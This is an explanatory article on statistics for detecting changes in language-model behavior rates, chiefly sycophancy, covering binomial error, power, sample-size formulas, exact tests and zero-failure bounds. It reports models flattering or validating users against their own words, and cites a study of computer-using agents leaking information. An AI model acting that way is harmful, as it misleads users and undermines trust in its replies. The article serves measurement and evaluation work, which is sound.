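# Number of Sampled Conversations Needed to Detect a Change in Language-Model Behavior Rates

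## Model replies as random draws from a rate

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same request in different ways. It may flatter a user one day and give a frank reply the next. Anyone who wants to know how often a model flatters people therefore has to estimate from a limited number of conversations. Companies update their models frequently, and users, outside testers and the companies themselves want to know whether each new version behaves differently from the last. The number of conversations they need depends on the rate, the size of the change and the risk of error they accept. Most of the statistics is the same as for coin flips and opinion polls, but language models differ in where the randomness comes from and in what counts as one observation.

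### Why replies vary

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. For example, if a user shows the model a business plan, the reply might open with "Great" (probability 0.7) or "Before" (0.3). Later words depend on earlier ones, so the first draw can determine whether the user reads praise or a list of problems.

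A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance entirely, but in practice some variation remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to changes in server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, the size of the batch changes with the load, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The results then differ slightly, sometimes by enough to make a different token the most probable.

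Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. At temperature 0.7, distinct texts made up about 99 percent of the runs. At temperature 0, the share fell to 24 percent for gpt-4o-mini and 9 percent for llama3.1-8b. Both models are now old, and replies with different wording can still show the same behavior, as when thirty differently phrased replies are all flattery. A tester records only whether each conversation shows the behavior.

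Differences between prompts add variation beyond that of random sampling. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question in seven equivalent wordings, collected five replies to each wording and marked every reply right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two replies by the model Qwen-3 8B disagreed in 6.6 percent of cases when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent when it differed. Wording had a larger effect than random sampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The study only paraphrased each question, whereas real users also ask different questions.

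### What a behavior rate belongs to

The main example here is sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes as a tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you." This reply validates the user even though it contradicts what the user wrote. A grader, who can be a person or another model, would mark it 1 for sycophantic, and would mark a reply that took the user's doubt seriously 0.

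The behavior rate is the share of conversations, within a stated kind of use, in which a model shows a given behavior. If each conversation is marked 1 when the behavior appears and 0 when it doesn't, the rate is the average mark over all such conversations. Cheng and colleagues measured one such rate on forum posts whose writers other forum members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, eleven models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

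A model's rate depends on the kind of use being tested. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) ran eight recent models through simulated conversations in which a user presses for agreement over five messages. Averaged over the models, the sycophancy rate was 57 percent in scenarios about family and friends and 30 percent in those about science and technology. Only 6 percent of the failures that the grader could locate occurred in the model's first reply, so a tester who sends only one message is measuring a different rate. The user's tone can also affect the rate. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) kept each situation fixed and added a line in which the user asked for reassurance or expressed distress. Across nine models, the added line often raised the rate.

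The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can matter more than any of this. When Pulipaka and colleagues used one that told GPT-6-Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent with no change to the model itself.

Huang and colleagues checked their grader, a language model, against human labels on 500 replies to requests for advice, and the two agreed on 86.4 percent of them. Some of the disagreement may be grading error, but some is probably about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviors qualify. The paper also points out that one benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while another ranks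 it as the least.

A sycophancy rate therefore depends on the model, the kind of use, the system prompt and the grader. Someone who compares an old model with a new one using different graders cannot tell whether the model or the grader changed the rate.

### From one conversation to many

Take a model with a behavior rate of 10 percent and hold three conversations with it, each on a fresh prompt from the same kind of use. Write S for a sycophantic conversation and N for one that isn't. If the conversations are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chances in the next, their probabilities multiply. There are eight possible sequences:

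| Sycophantic conversations | Sequences | Probability of each sequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | NNN | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 1 | SNN, NSN, NNS | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.243 |
| 2 | SSN, SNS, NSS | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.027 |
| 3 | SSS | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.001 |

Almost three times in four, then, a tester who holds three conversations with this model meets no sycophancy at all.

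The same reasoning works for any number of conversations n and any rate p. A particular sequence with k sycophantic conversations has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The number of such sequences is C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!), where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Multiplying the two gives the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

For n = 3 and k = 1, this is 3 × 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.243, as in the table. The average count over many repetitions is np, here 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Weighting each count in the table by its probability gives the same average, 1 × 0.243 + 2 × 0.027 + 3 × 0.001 = 0.3.

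A tester also needs to know how far a sample is likely to stray from that average. Score one conversation 1 or 0. Its squared distance from the average p is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p. The mean of that squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Variances of independent conversations add, so the count has variance np(1 − p). The observed rate is the count divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

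standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 10 percent, the standard error with 100 conversations is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Halving it to 1.5 points takes 400 conversations, four times as many, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for tests with yes-or-no scores and turns it into a 95 percent confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate. If 10 conversations out of 100 are sycophantic, the interval runs from 4.1 to 15.9 percent. The 95 percent describes the method: if many testers each drew their own sample and computed their own interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. (The shortcut needs a reasonable number of events. With none in the sample it returns an interval of zero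 width, which is absurd.)

Published results closely match the rule that an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was sycophantic in 42.0 percent of a random subset of 100 of Pulipaka and colleagues' scenarios (interval 32.8 to 51.8) and in 42.3 percent of the full set of 390 (interval 37.4 to 47.2). Using nearly four times as many conversations roughly halved the interval's width and barely changed the estimate.

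A formula with a single p works even when prompts differ widely, provided each conversation starts from a freshly drawn prompt. Suppose 80 percent of prompts never lead to sycophancy and the other 20 percent do so half the time, so the overall rate is p = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the draw of replies. Here the choice of prompts contributes 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04, and the draw of replies contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The sum is 0.09, which equals p(1 − p).

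Rerunning the same hundred prompts varies only the replies, so the results would scatter by about √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points, while the real uncertainty about this kind of use is 3 points. Agreement between reruns is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. For example, *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centric model, reports three runs of every benchmark. Almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than a point, though on one benchmark of only 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy rates changed by 3 to 5 points between reruns. Several replies to each of a few prompts are also not independent, so the simple formula underestimates the error.

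The standard error also doesn't account for grader errors. For 10,000 independent conversations and a sycophancy rate of 10 percent, the standard error is √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. But a grader that wrongly flags 2 percent of the conversations without sycophancy would by itself raise the observed rate by 1.8 points.

### False alarms and power

Suppose a tester knows from long experience that the old model shows a behavior in 10 percent of conversations (the baseline rate), and plans 20 conversations with the new model. If the rate hasn't changed, the behavior will appear in 2 of them on average. The tester decides beforehand to report a rise if it appears in 5 or more.

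Chance alone will sometimes produce 5 replies with the behavior in a sample of 20. With n = 20 and p = 0.1, the binomial formula gives probabilities of 0.122, 0.270, 0.285, 0.190 and 0.090 for counts of 0 to 4. These add up to 0.957, which leaves 4.3 percent for 5 or more. If the test treats 5 or more as a change, this is its false-alarm rate, the chance of finding a change when the rate has not changed. Testers usually set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

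If the new model's true rate is 30 percent, the same sum with p = 0.3 gives a 76 percent chance of reaching 5. This is the test's power, the chance of detecting a real change of a given size, and the usual aim is 80 percent. For a rise to 20 percent, the power is only 37 percent, so this tester would miss a doubling of the rate 63 percent of the time.

Lowering the threshold to 4 raises the power against a 30 percent rate to 89 percent, but it also triples the false-alarm rate, to 13 percent. With 20 conversations, the tester can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both takes more conversations. This example also assumes that the tester knows the baseline rate exactly. More often, that rate is also estimated from a sample, which adds error.

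### Three questions with different answers

People who ask how many conversations a test needs may be asking any of three questions. The answers differ enormously, even for the same model with the same 10 percent rate.

One clear case is enough to show that a behavior occurs, so the tester only needs enough conversations to make seeing a case likely. If the behavior occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 10 percent, that chance is 0.9^28 = 0.052 for 28 conversations and 0.047 for 29, so the tester needs 29 conversations for a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. At a rate of 1 percent, the tester needs 299.

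To estimate how often a behavior occurs, the tester has to choose a precision. For a 95 percent interval of 5 percentage points either way, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.05, which gives n = 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.05² = 138.3, rounded up to 139 conversations.

Detecting a change in the rate means comparing two observed rates, each with its own error, so the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. For a rise from 10 to 15 percent, with n conversations per model, that variance is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.85)/n = 0.2175/n. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold for reporting a change is 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors in total. So n = 2.8² × 0.2175 / 0.05² = 682.1, which means 683 conversations with each model and 1,366 altogether. For a rise half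 as large, from 10 to 12.5 percent, the same calculation gives 2,501 conversations with each model.

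## One tester and a rise in sycophancy from 5 to 10 percent

Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and the share of conversations in which it is sycophantic rises from 5 to 10 percent. If the service handles a million conversations a day, the update adds 50,000 sycophantic conversations a day. A single tester who tries the new model on launch day sees a tiny part of this traffic and will probably not notice the change.

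The calculations below use 20, 50 and 100 conversations as illustrative sizes, because informal testing leaves few records. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics*, nearly all of them technical people who answered a call on social media. They found that 82 percent had "vibe-tested" a model, meaning they had judged it by trying their own prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar practice inside the company, where experts "spend significant time interacting with each new model before launch", but does not give the number of conversations.

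Published advice gives sample sizes, but mostly for purposes other than detecting a change in a rate. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, tell developers to review at least 100 records of user sessions and to continue until they find no new kinds of failure. That is a sensible number for finding failures, because a failure that occurs in 5 percent of sessions has a 99.4 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 (1 − 0.95^100). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) usually have large effects. It adds that mature agents may need larger sets to detect smaller effects. A rise from 5 to 10 percent is a small effect in this sense, even though it doubles the rate.

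### Setting an alarm when the old rate is known

The easiest case is again a tester who knows the old rate exactly, here 5 percent, and decides beforehand at what count to report a rise. For 20 conversations with the new model, the binomial distribution gives these chances:

| Sycophantic conversations out of 20 | Chance if the rate is 5 percent | Chance if the rate is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95^20 = 0.358 | 0.9^20 = 0.122 |
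| 1 | 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 = 0.377 | 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 = 0.270 |
| 2 | 190 × 0.05² × 0.95^18 = 0.189 | 190 × 0.1² × 0.9^18 = 0.285 |
| 3 | 1,140 × 0.05³ × 0.95^17 = 0.060 | 1,140 × 0.1³ × 0.9^17 = 0.190 |
| 4 or more | the remainder, 0.016 | the remainder, 0.133 |

If the alarm threshold were 3 sycophantic conversations, an unchanged model would trigger it more than 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5 percent. The threshold therefore has to be 4, which lowers the false alarm rate to 1.6 percent. But a model whose rate has doubled reaches 4 only 13 percent of the time, so the tester reports nothing in the other 87 percent of cases.

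The same steps for larger samples give these results:

| Conversations | Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Power against a 10 percent rate | Average observed rate when the alarm correctly goes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 1.6 percent | 13 percent | 22 percent |
| 50 | 6 or more | 3.8 percent | 38 percent | 14 percent |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8 percent | 55 percent | 12 percent |

Counts are whole numbers, so the false-alarm rate changes in jumps and is rarely close to 5 percent. With 100 conversations, for example, raising the alarm at 9 sycophantic conversations would give a false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent, so the tester has to use 10 and loses some power. The test then detects the doubling only slightly more than half the time.

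The last column shows that small samples also lead testers to overstate the changes they catch. With 20 conversations, the alarm goes off only if the observed rate is at least 20 percent, which is double the true rate of 10 percent. Testers who catch the change report a rate of 22 percent on average. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that estimates that pass the significance threshold in underpowered evaluations tend to be exaggerated, because unusually large estimates are the most likely to pass.

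### Two models, 20 conversations each

Few testers know the old rate exactly. More often, a tester holds conversations with each model and compares how many were sycophantic. With 20 conversations per model, the average counts are 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one, and chance easily reverses a gap that small.

We can work out how often this happens from the table above. The two models tie when their counts are equal, so the chance of a tie is 0.358 × 0.122 + 0.377 × 0.270 + 0.189 × 0.285 + 0.060 × 0.190, plus a little for higher counts, which comes to 21 percent. The new model looks better when its count is lower than the old one's, and the chances of those cases add up to 17 percent.

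The model that is twice as sycophantic looks equal or better in about three sessions out of eight. With 50 conversations per model, it looks better 12 percent of the time and ties 10 percent of the time. It looks worse the other 78 percent of the time, but usually by a margin that an unchanged model could also have produced.

### Deriving the sample size

To find how many conversations are enough, let p₁ be the old rate, p₂ the new rate, p̄ their average, and n the number of conversations with each model. The derivation treats the difference between the two observed rates as following a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

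The tester first sets a threshold for reporting a change. If both models had the same rate p̄, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). In a two-sided test, which covers both rises and falls, the tester keeps false alarms at 5 percent by reporting a change only when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

Next, suppose the rates really are p₁ and p₂. The observed difference now centers on p₂ − p₁, with a standard error of √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). On a normal curve, 80 percent of results lie above the point 0.8416 standard errors below the center. For 80 percent power, that point has to coincide with the threshold:

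p₂ − p₁ = 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.8416 √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, uses this formula and credits it to a 1981 textbook by the statistician Joseph Fleiss. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, p̄ is 0.075. The first square root is √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) = 0.3725, and the second is √(0.0475 + 0.09) = 0.3708. So n = (0.7301 + 0.3121)² / 0.05² = 434.4, which means 435 conversations with each model and 870 altogether. (The shorter calculation used earlier for a rise from 10 to 15 percent applies the second standard error throughout. Here it would give 432.)

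Counts are whole numbers but the normal curve is continuous, so some statisticians add a continuity correction. It replaces n with (n/4) × [1 + √(1 + 4/(n(p₂ − p₁)))]², which raises the requirement to 474 conversations per model. StatPages' *Proportion Difference Power / Sample Size Calculation* shows both the corrected and uncorrected sample sizes. In the free statistics program R, the command power.prop.test(p1 = 0.05, p2 = 0.10, power = 0.80) returns the uncorrected figure, and UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* has a worked example with other rates.

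Several choices can reduce the number. A tester who cares only about rises can replace 1.96 with 1.645, which lowers the requirement to 343 per model, provided they make that choice before seeing any results. Knowing the baseline helps much more. With the old rate fixed at exactly 5 percent, only the new model's count is uncertain, and the formula becomes:

n = [1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.8416 √(p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)² = (0.4272 + 0.2525)² / 0.0025 ≈ 185

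That is 185 conversations in all, compared with 870 when both rates are unknown. A company with 2,000 graded conversations with the old model on file needs only slightly more, about 213 with the new one. However, the old conversations must come from the same kind of use as the new ones, and the same grader must have marked both sets. Testing both models on the same prompts can also help, because differences between prompts then partly cancel out.

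### What 50 conversations can detect

The formula can also be used to find the chance of detecting the change with a given number of conversations. With 50 conversations per model, the threshold for reporting a change is 1.96 × 0.3725/√50 = 0.103, or 10.3 percentage points. The true difference is only 5 points, so the observed difference reaches the threshold only if random variation raises it by more than another 5 points, which happens about 16 percent of the time.

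From a baseline of 5 percent, the smallest increase a test can detect with 80 percent power is about 36 percentage points with 20 conversations per model, about 20 points with 50, and 12 or 13 points with 100. Samples of these sizes can catch an update that has gone badly wrong, which fits Anthropic's advice about early changes with large effects. They are of little use for checking whether a generally well-behaved model has become somewhat worse.

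Some researchers now publish the minimum detectable change with their results. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often computer-using agents disclose information they should not, reports a minimum of 17.2 points for a part of the study with 50 cases and 11.7 points for the main part with 117, both at 80 percent power. The minimum depends on the baseline rate as well as the sample size, which is why the 50-case figure differs a little from the 20 points calculated here. The paper's samples were easily large enough to detect its largest contrast, between a model that leaked in 14 percent of cases and one that leaked in 98 percent.

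*Capable but Careless* also reports retrospective power, the power to detect a difference as large as the one it observed. Jarmak argues against this because it mostly restates the p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed). The larger the observed difference, the higher the retrospective power, whatever the true difference is. Jarmak recommends calculating power for the smallest change that would alter a decision, chosen in advance. For example, a company that would withdraw an update over a rise of 5 points should plan a test that can detect a rise of that size.

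*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) planned its sample size this way. It measured how often a model that grades agents for safety changes its verdict when someone rewords the policy it applies. It used 300 cases to have more than 85 percent power to detect an excess of 5 points over the grader's normal inconsistency. This is fewer than the 435 per model above, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the grader judged the same cases again under each wording.

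### Doublings from lower baselines

Many behaviors that worry developers are much rarer than 5 percent. The formula gives the following sample sizes for detecting a doubling with 80 percent power:

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations per model | Shortcut, 23.5/p | Expected cases, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 199 | 235 | 20 and 40 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 435 | 470 | 22 and 44 |
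| 2 percent | 4 percent | 1,141 | 1,175 | 23 and 46 |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 2,319 | 2,350 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.5 percent | 1 percent | 4,673 | 4,700 | 23 and 47 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | about 23,500 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

The shortcut treats 1 − p as 1, which is nearly true when the old rate p is small. Both expressions under the square roots are then about 3p, so n is roughly (1.96 + 0.8416)² × 3p/p² = 7.85 × 3/p, or about 23.5/p. The shortcut slightly overstates n when p is 5 percent and is almost exact when p is below 1 percent.

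The sample has to grow so quickly because the tester needs about the same number of cases at every low baseline, roughly 23 from the old model and 47 from the new one (last column). A behavior that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many conversations. At two minutes per conversation, one person could read the 870 conversations for the 5-to-10 comparison in 29 hours. Reading the 47,000 for a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take nearly 1,570 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, so in practice a model has to do the grading.

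Small absolute changes take many conversations to detect at any baseline. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent takes 8,158 conversations per model, nearly nineteen times as many as a rise to 10 percent. Small differences in accuracy scores are also hard to detect. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed the published scores of nine older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' answers as unrelated. A question-by-question comparison might have found more of the gaps significant.

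### Exact and approximate tests

All these sample sizes rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how well this works in small evaluations. It simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with preset true rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval (1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate) did so only 92.5 percent of the time.

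The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the usual interval can do worse when the true rate is low. For a true rate of 5 percent, adding up the binomial probabilities shows that the interval contains the truth 64 percent of the time with 20 conversations, 92 percent with 50 and 88 percent with 100. Most of the failures with 20 conversations come from samples with no sycophancy, where the interval has zero width. The drop between 50 and 100 again comes from whole-number counts. With 100 conversations, a sample with two cases produces an interval that ends at 4.7 percent, just below the true rate, and samples with one case or none produce intervals that end even lower.

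Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays reasonable at low counts, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the rate. For 5 sycophantic conversations out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 4.3 to 21.4 percent, so it contains both the old rate of 5 percent and the new rate of 10 percent.

Fisher's exact test is also an exact method, and it compares two models. Say the old model was sycophantic in 2 of 50 conversations and the new one in 6 of 50. If the models do not differ, the 8 sycophantic conversations are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100, and the chance that exactly 6 come from the new model is C(50, 6) × C(50, 2) / C(100, 8) = 0.105. The chances for 7 and 8 are 0.027 and 0.003, so the chance of 6 or more is 0.134. Doubling this to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction gives a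 p-value of 0.27. The normal approximation gives 0.14 for the same counts.

Sometimes the result depends on which test is used. With 0 cases in one sample of 50 and 4 in another, the approximate test finds a significant change (p = 0.04), but Fisher's test does not (p = 0.12).

Fisher's test is safer because it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent whatever rate the two models share. The approximate test can exceed that limit; with 50 conversations per model and a shared rate of 50 percent, its false-alarm rate is 5.7 percent. But Fisher's test has less power, and the loss is large at low counts. With 50 conversations per model, it raises a false alarm less than 1 percent of the time when both models have a rate of 5 percent, and it detects a real rise to 10 percent only 6 percent of the time. The approximate test detects that rise 14 percent of the time, calculated over every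 possible pair of counts (the smooth formula gave 16 percent). For 80 percent power with Fisher's test, a tester needs roughly the continuity-corrected figure of 474 conversations per model.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian method for small comparisons, partly because it avoids this excess caution, and people also find its answer easier to use. If the tester assumes beforehand that every rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely for each model, then 2 sycophantic responses out of 50 from the old model and 6 out of 50 from the new one give a 92 percent probability that the new model has the higher rate. This figure comes from the same counts as the p-value of 0.27, though it sounds much stronger, and it depends partly on the starting assumption. That assumption treats the two models' rates as unrelated, whereas most updates probably leave most behaviors close to where they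 were. A tester who assumed the two rates were likely to be close would get a lower probability. All of these methods are limited by having only eight sycophantic responses to work with.

### When the test finds nothing

A tester who compares 50 conversations per model will usually find no significant difference, even though the rate has doubled. This result does not show that the update left sycophancy unchanged. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against the same inference, using the example of a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the difference they were looking for had existed, they would have had a 5 percent chance of finding it. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence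 interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

The launch tester's position is only a little better, because a non-significant result is almost as likely if the rate has doubled (about 84 percent) as if nothing has changed (about 95 percent). Such a result should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion. If someone initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, their probability of a doubling would fall only from 50 percent to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.95), or 47 percent.

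If the old model is sycophantic in 3 of 50 conversations and the new one in 5 of 50, the observed rise is 4 points. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a 95 percent interval for the difference that runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 16. Readers learn far more from that range than from a report of "no significant change".

A tester can collect evidence that a rate has risen by less than some chosen limit, though no finite sample can show that the change is exactly zero. For a limit of 5 percentage points, the upper end of the interval for the difference must fall below 5 points. If both models have a true rate of 5 percent, an 80 percent chance of this result requires n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.05² = 298.3, or 299 conversations per model. A limit of 1 point requires about 7,460 per model.

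### Ten testers pool their counts

Many people try a new model on the day it comes out. If ten of them each hold 50 conversations with the old model and 50 with the new one, together they have 500 per model. The threshold for reporting a change falls to 1.96 × 0.3725/√500 = 0.033, or 3.3 points, which is below the true difference of 5 points, and the power rises to 85 percent.

Those same ten people would probably reach the wrong conclusion if each analyzed their own results and they then voted. With 16 percent power each, one or two would report a change on average, and the other eight or nine would report none. Altman and Bland describe a similar case in medicine. Only five of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack had found a significant effect, but the combined data showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. They write that the lack of significance in most of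 the trials long delayed recognition of the main drug's value.

Relying on the one or two testers who did report a change would not work either. If nothing has changed and each of ten testers accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one of them reports a change is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. All the testers have to pool their counts, including those who noticed nothing. Social media makes this difficult, because people are more likely to post about startling replies than ordinary ones.

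Pooling also requires independent conversations. If all ten testers copy the same five prompts from a popular post, they learn far less than they would from 500 separate conversations. The testers should also divide their conversations between the models in the same proportion, because otherwise the pooled results can show a change that didn't happen. Suppose an update changed nothing and two testers compare the models. One asks about family quarrels, where both models have a rate of 20 percent, and holds 80 conversations with the new model and 20 with the old. The other asks about science, where both have a rate of 5 percent, and holds 20 with the new model and 80 with the old. On average, the new model will be sycophantic in 16 + 1 = 17 of its 100 conversations and the old one in 4 + 4 = 8 of its 100, so the pooled rate more than doubles even though neither model's rate differs on either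 topic. Comparing the models within each tester's results before combining the differences avoids this problem.

### Belief in the law of small numbers

Most people do not expect to need 435 conversations per model, and training in statistics helps less than one might hope. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) reports the results of a questionnaire given to psychologists at two professional meetings, one of them for mathematical psychologists. In the first question, an experiment with 20 subjects had confirmed the respondent's theory with z = 2.23, meaning the result was 2.23 standard errors from zero. Respondents had to estimate the chance that 10 more subjects, analyzed separately, would give a significant result in a one-sided test.

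The median answer was 85 percent. A reasonable answer is about 48 percent, and only 9 of the 84 respondents came close to it. If the true effect is exactly the size observed in the first group, half as many subjects should produce an average z of 2.23/√2 = 1.58. This is just below the one-sided test's threshold of 1.645, so slightly fewer than half of all repetitions will pass.

A second sample can also fail to confirm a real rise in sycophancy. A tester with a known baseline of 5 percent sees 6 cases in 50 conversations, just enough for an alarm, and checks the finding with 25 more. The alarm threshold for 25 conversations has to be 4 cases. Even if the true rate is the 12 percent seen in the first sample, the second sample reaches that threshold only 35 percent of the time. Otherwise, the tester may well conclude that the first finding was a fluke or that the company has quietly fixed the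 model.

Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers readily look for such explanations. Another of their questions described a student who had found a surprising effect in 40 animals and then a weaker one, in the same direction but not significant, in 20 more. The most popular advice, chosen by 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, although that difference was well within the range of chance. Readers of launch-day reports can easily make the same mistake. If two people each hold 50 conversations with a model whose sycophancy rate is 10 percent, their counts will differ by 4 or more about 24 percent of the time. One might report 3 cases and the other 7, and readers might attribute the gap to the time of day, the prompts or a secret second version of the model.

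The psychologists' mistake seems likely to carry over to chatbot testing because it concerns samples in general, though they were answering questions about experiments and testers may not share their intuitions. The mathematical psychologists did practically no better than the audience at the general meeting. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that research experience would help much, because a researcher can nearly always find a reason for a chance difference. They recommended calculating the power before starting a study, and wrote that this will often show the study isn't worth running unless the sample is, for instance, four times as large. For the tester with 50 conversations per model, using 200 instead would raise the power from 16 to about 48 percent.

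## What a session with no failures proves

Testers often look for faults so serious that they hope to find none. Suppose someone holds 50 conversations with a new model, checks every reply, and finds no advice to stop taking prescribed medicine. The observed rate is 0 percent, but the true rate may be higher. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors doesn't show how much higher, because its width is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article for emergency physicians, notes the same problem in clinical studies and adds that studies without adverse events commonly report no interval.

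### The rule of three

A tester can still ask how high the rate could be before a clean session became surprising. At a rate p, the chance of no failure in 50 independent conversations is (1 − p)^50. For a rate of 2 percent this is 36 percent, so clean sessions would be common. For 10 percent it is only 0.5 percent. By the usual convention, the tester rules out every rate at which a clean session would have less than a 5 percent chance. The highest remaining rate solves:

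(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root gives the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Conversations, all clean | Rule of three | Exact 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 percent | 25.9 percent |
| 20 | 15 percent | 13.9 percent |
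| 50 | 6 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 2.95 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 0.299 percent |

After 50 conversations with no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. This doesn't rule out the old model's 5 percent sycophancy rate from the previous section.

The 3/n shortcut always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula, so it is conservative. The gap matters only in very small samples. For two conversations, 3/n gives 150 percent, which is impossible, while the exact bound is 78 percent.

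For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 = −4.605, and the exact bound for 50 conversations rises to 8.8 percent. For 95 percent confidence, some software puts only 2.5 percent in the upper tail, as it would for an ordinary two-sided interval, which makes the bound about 3.7/n, or 7.1 percent for 50 conversations. Two people can therefore correctly report different 95 percent bounds for the same session.

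### Perfect records in surgery

The rule became widely known through medicine. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record so far and an airline that had never had a fatality.

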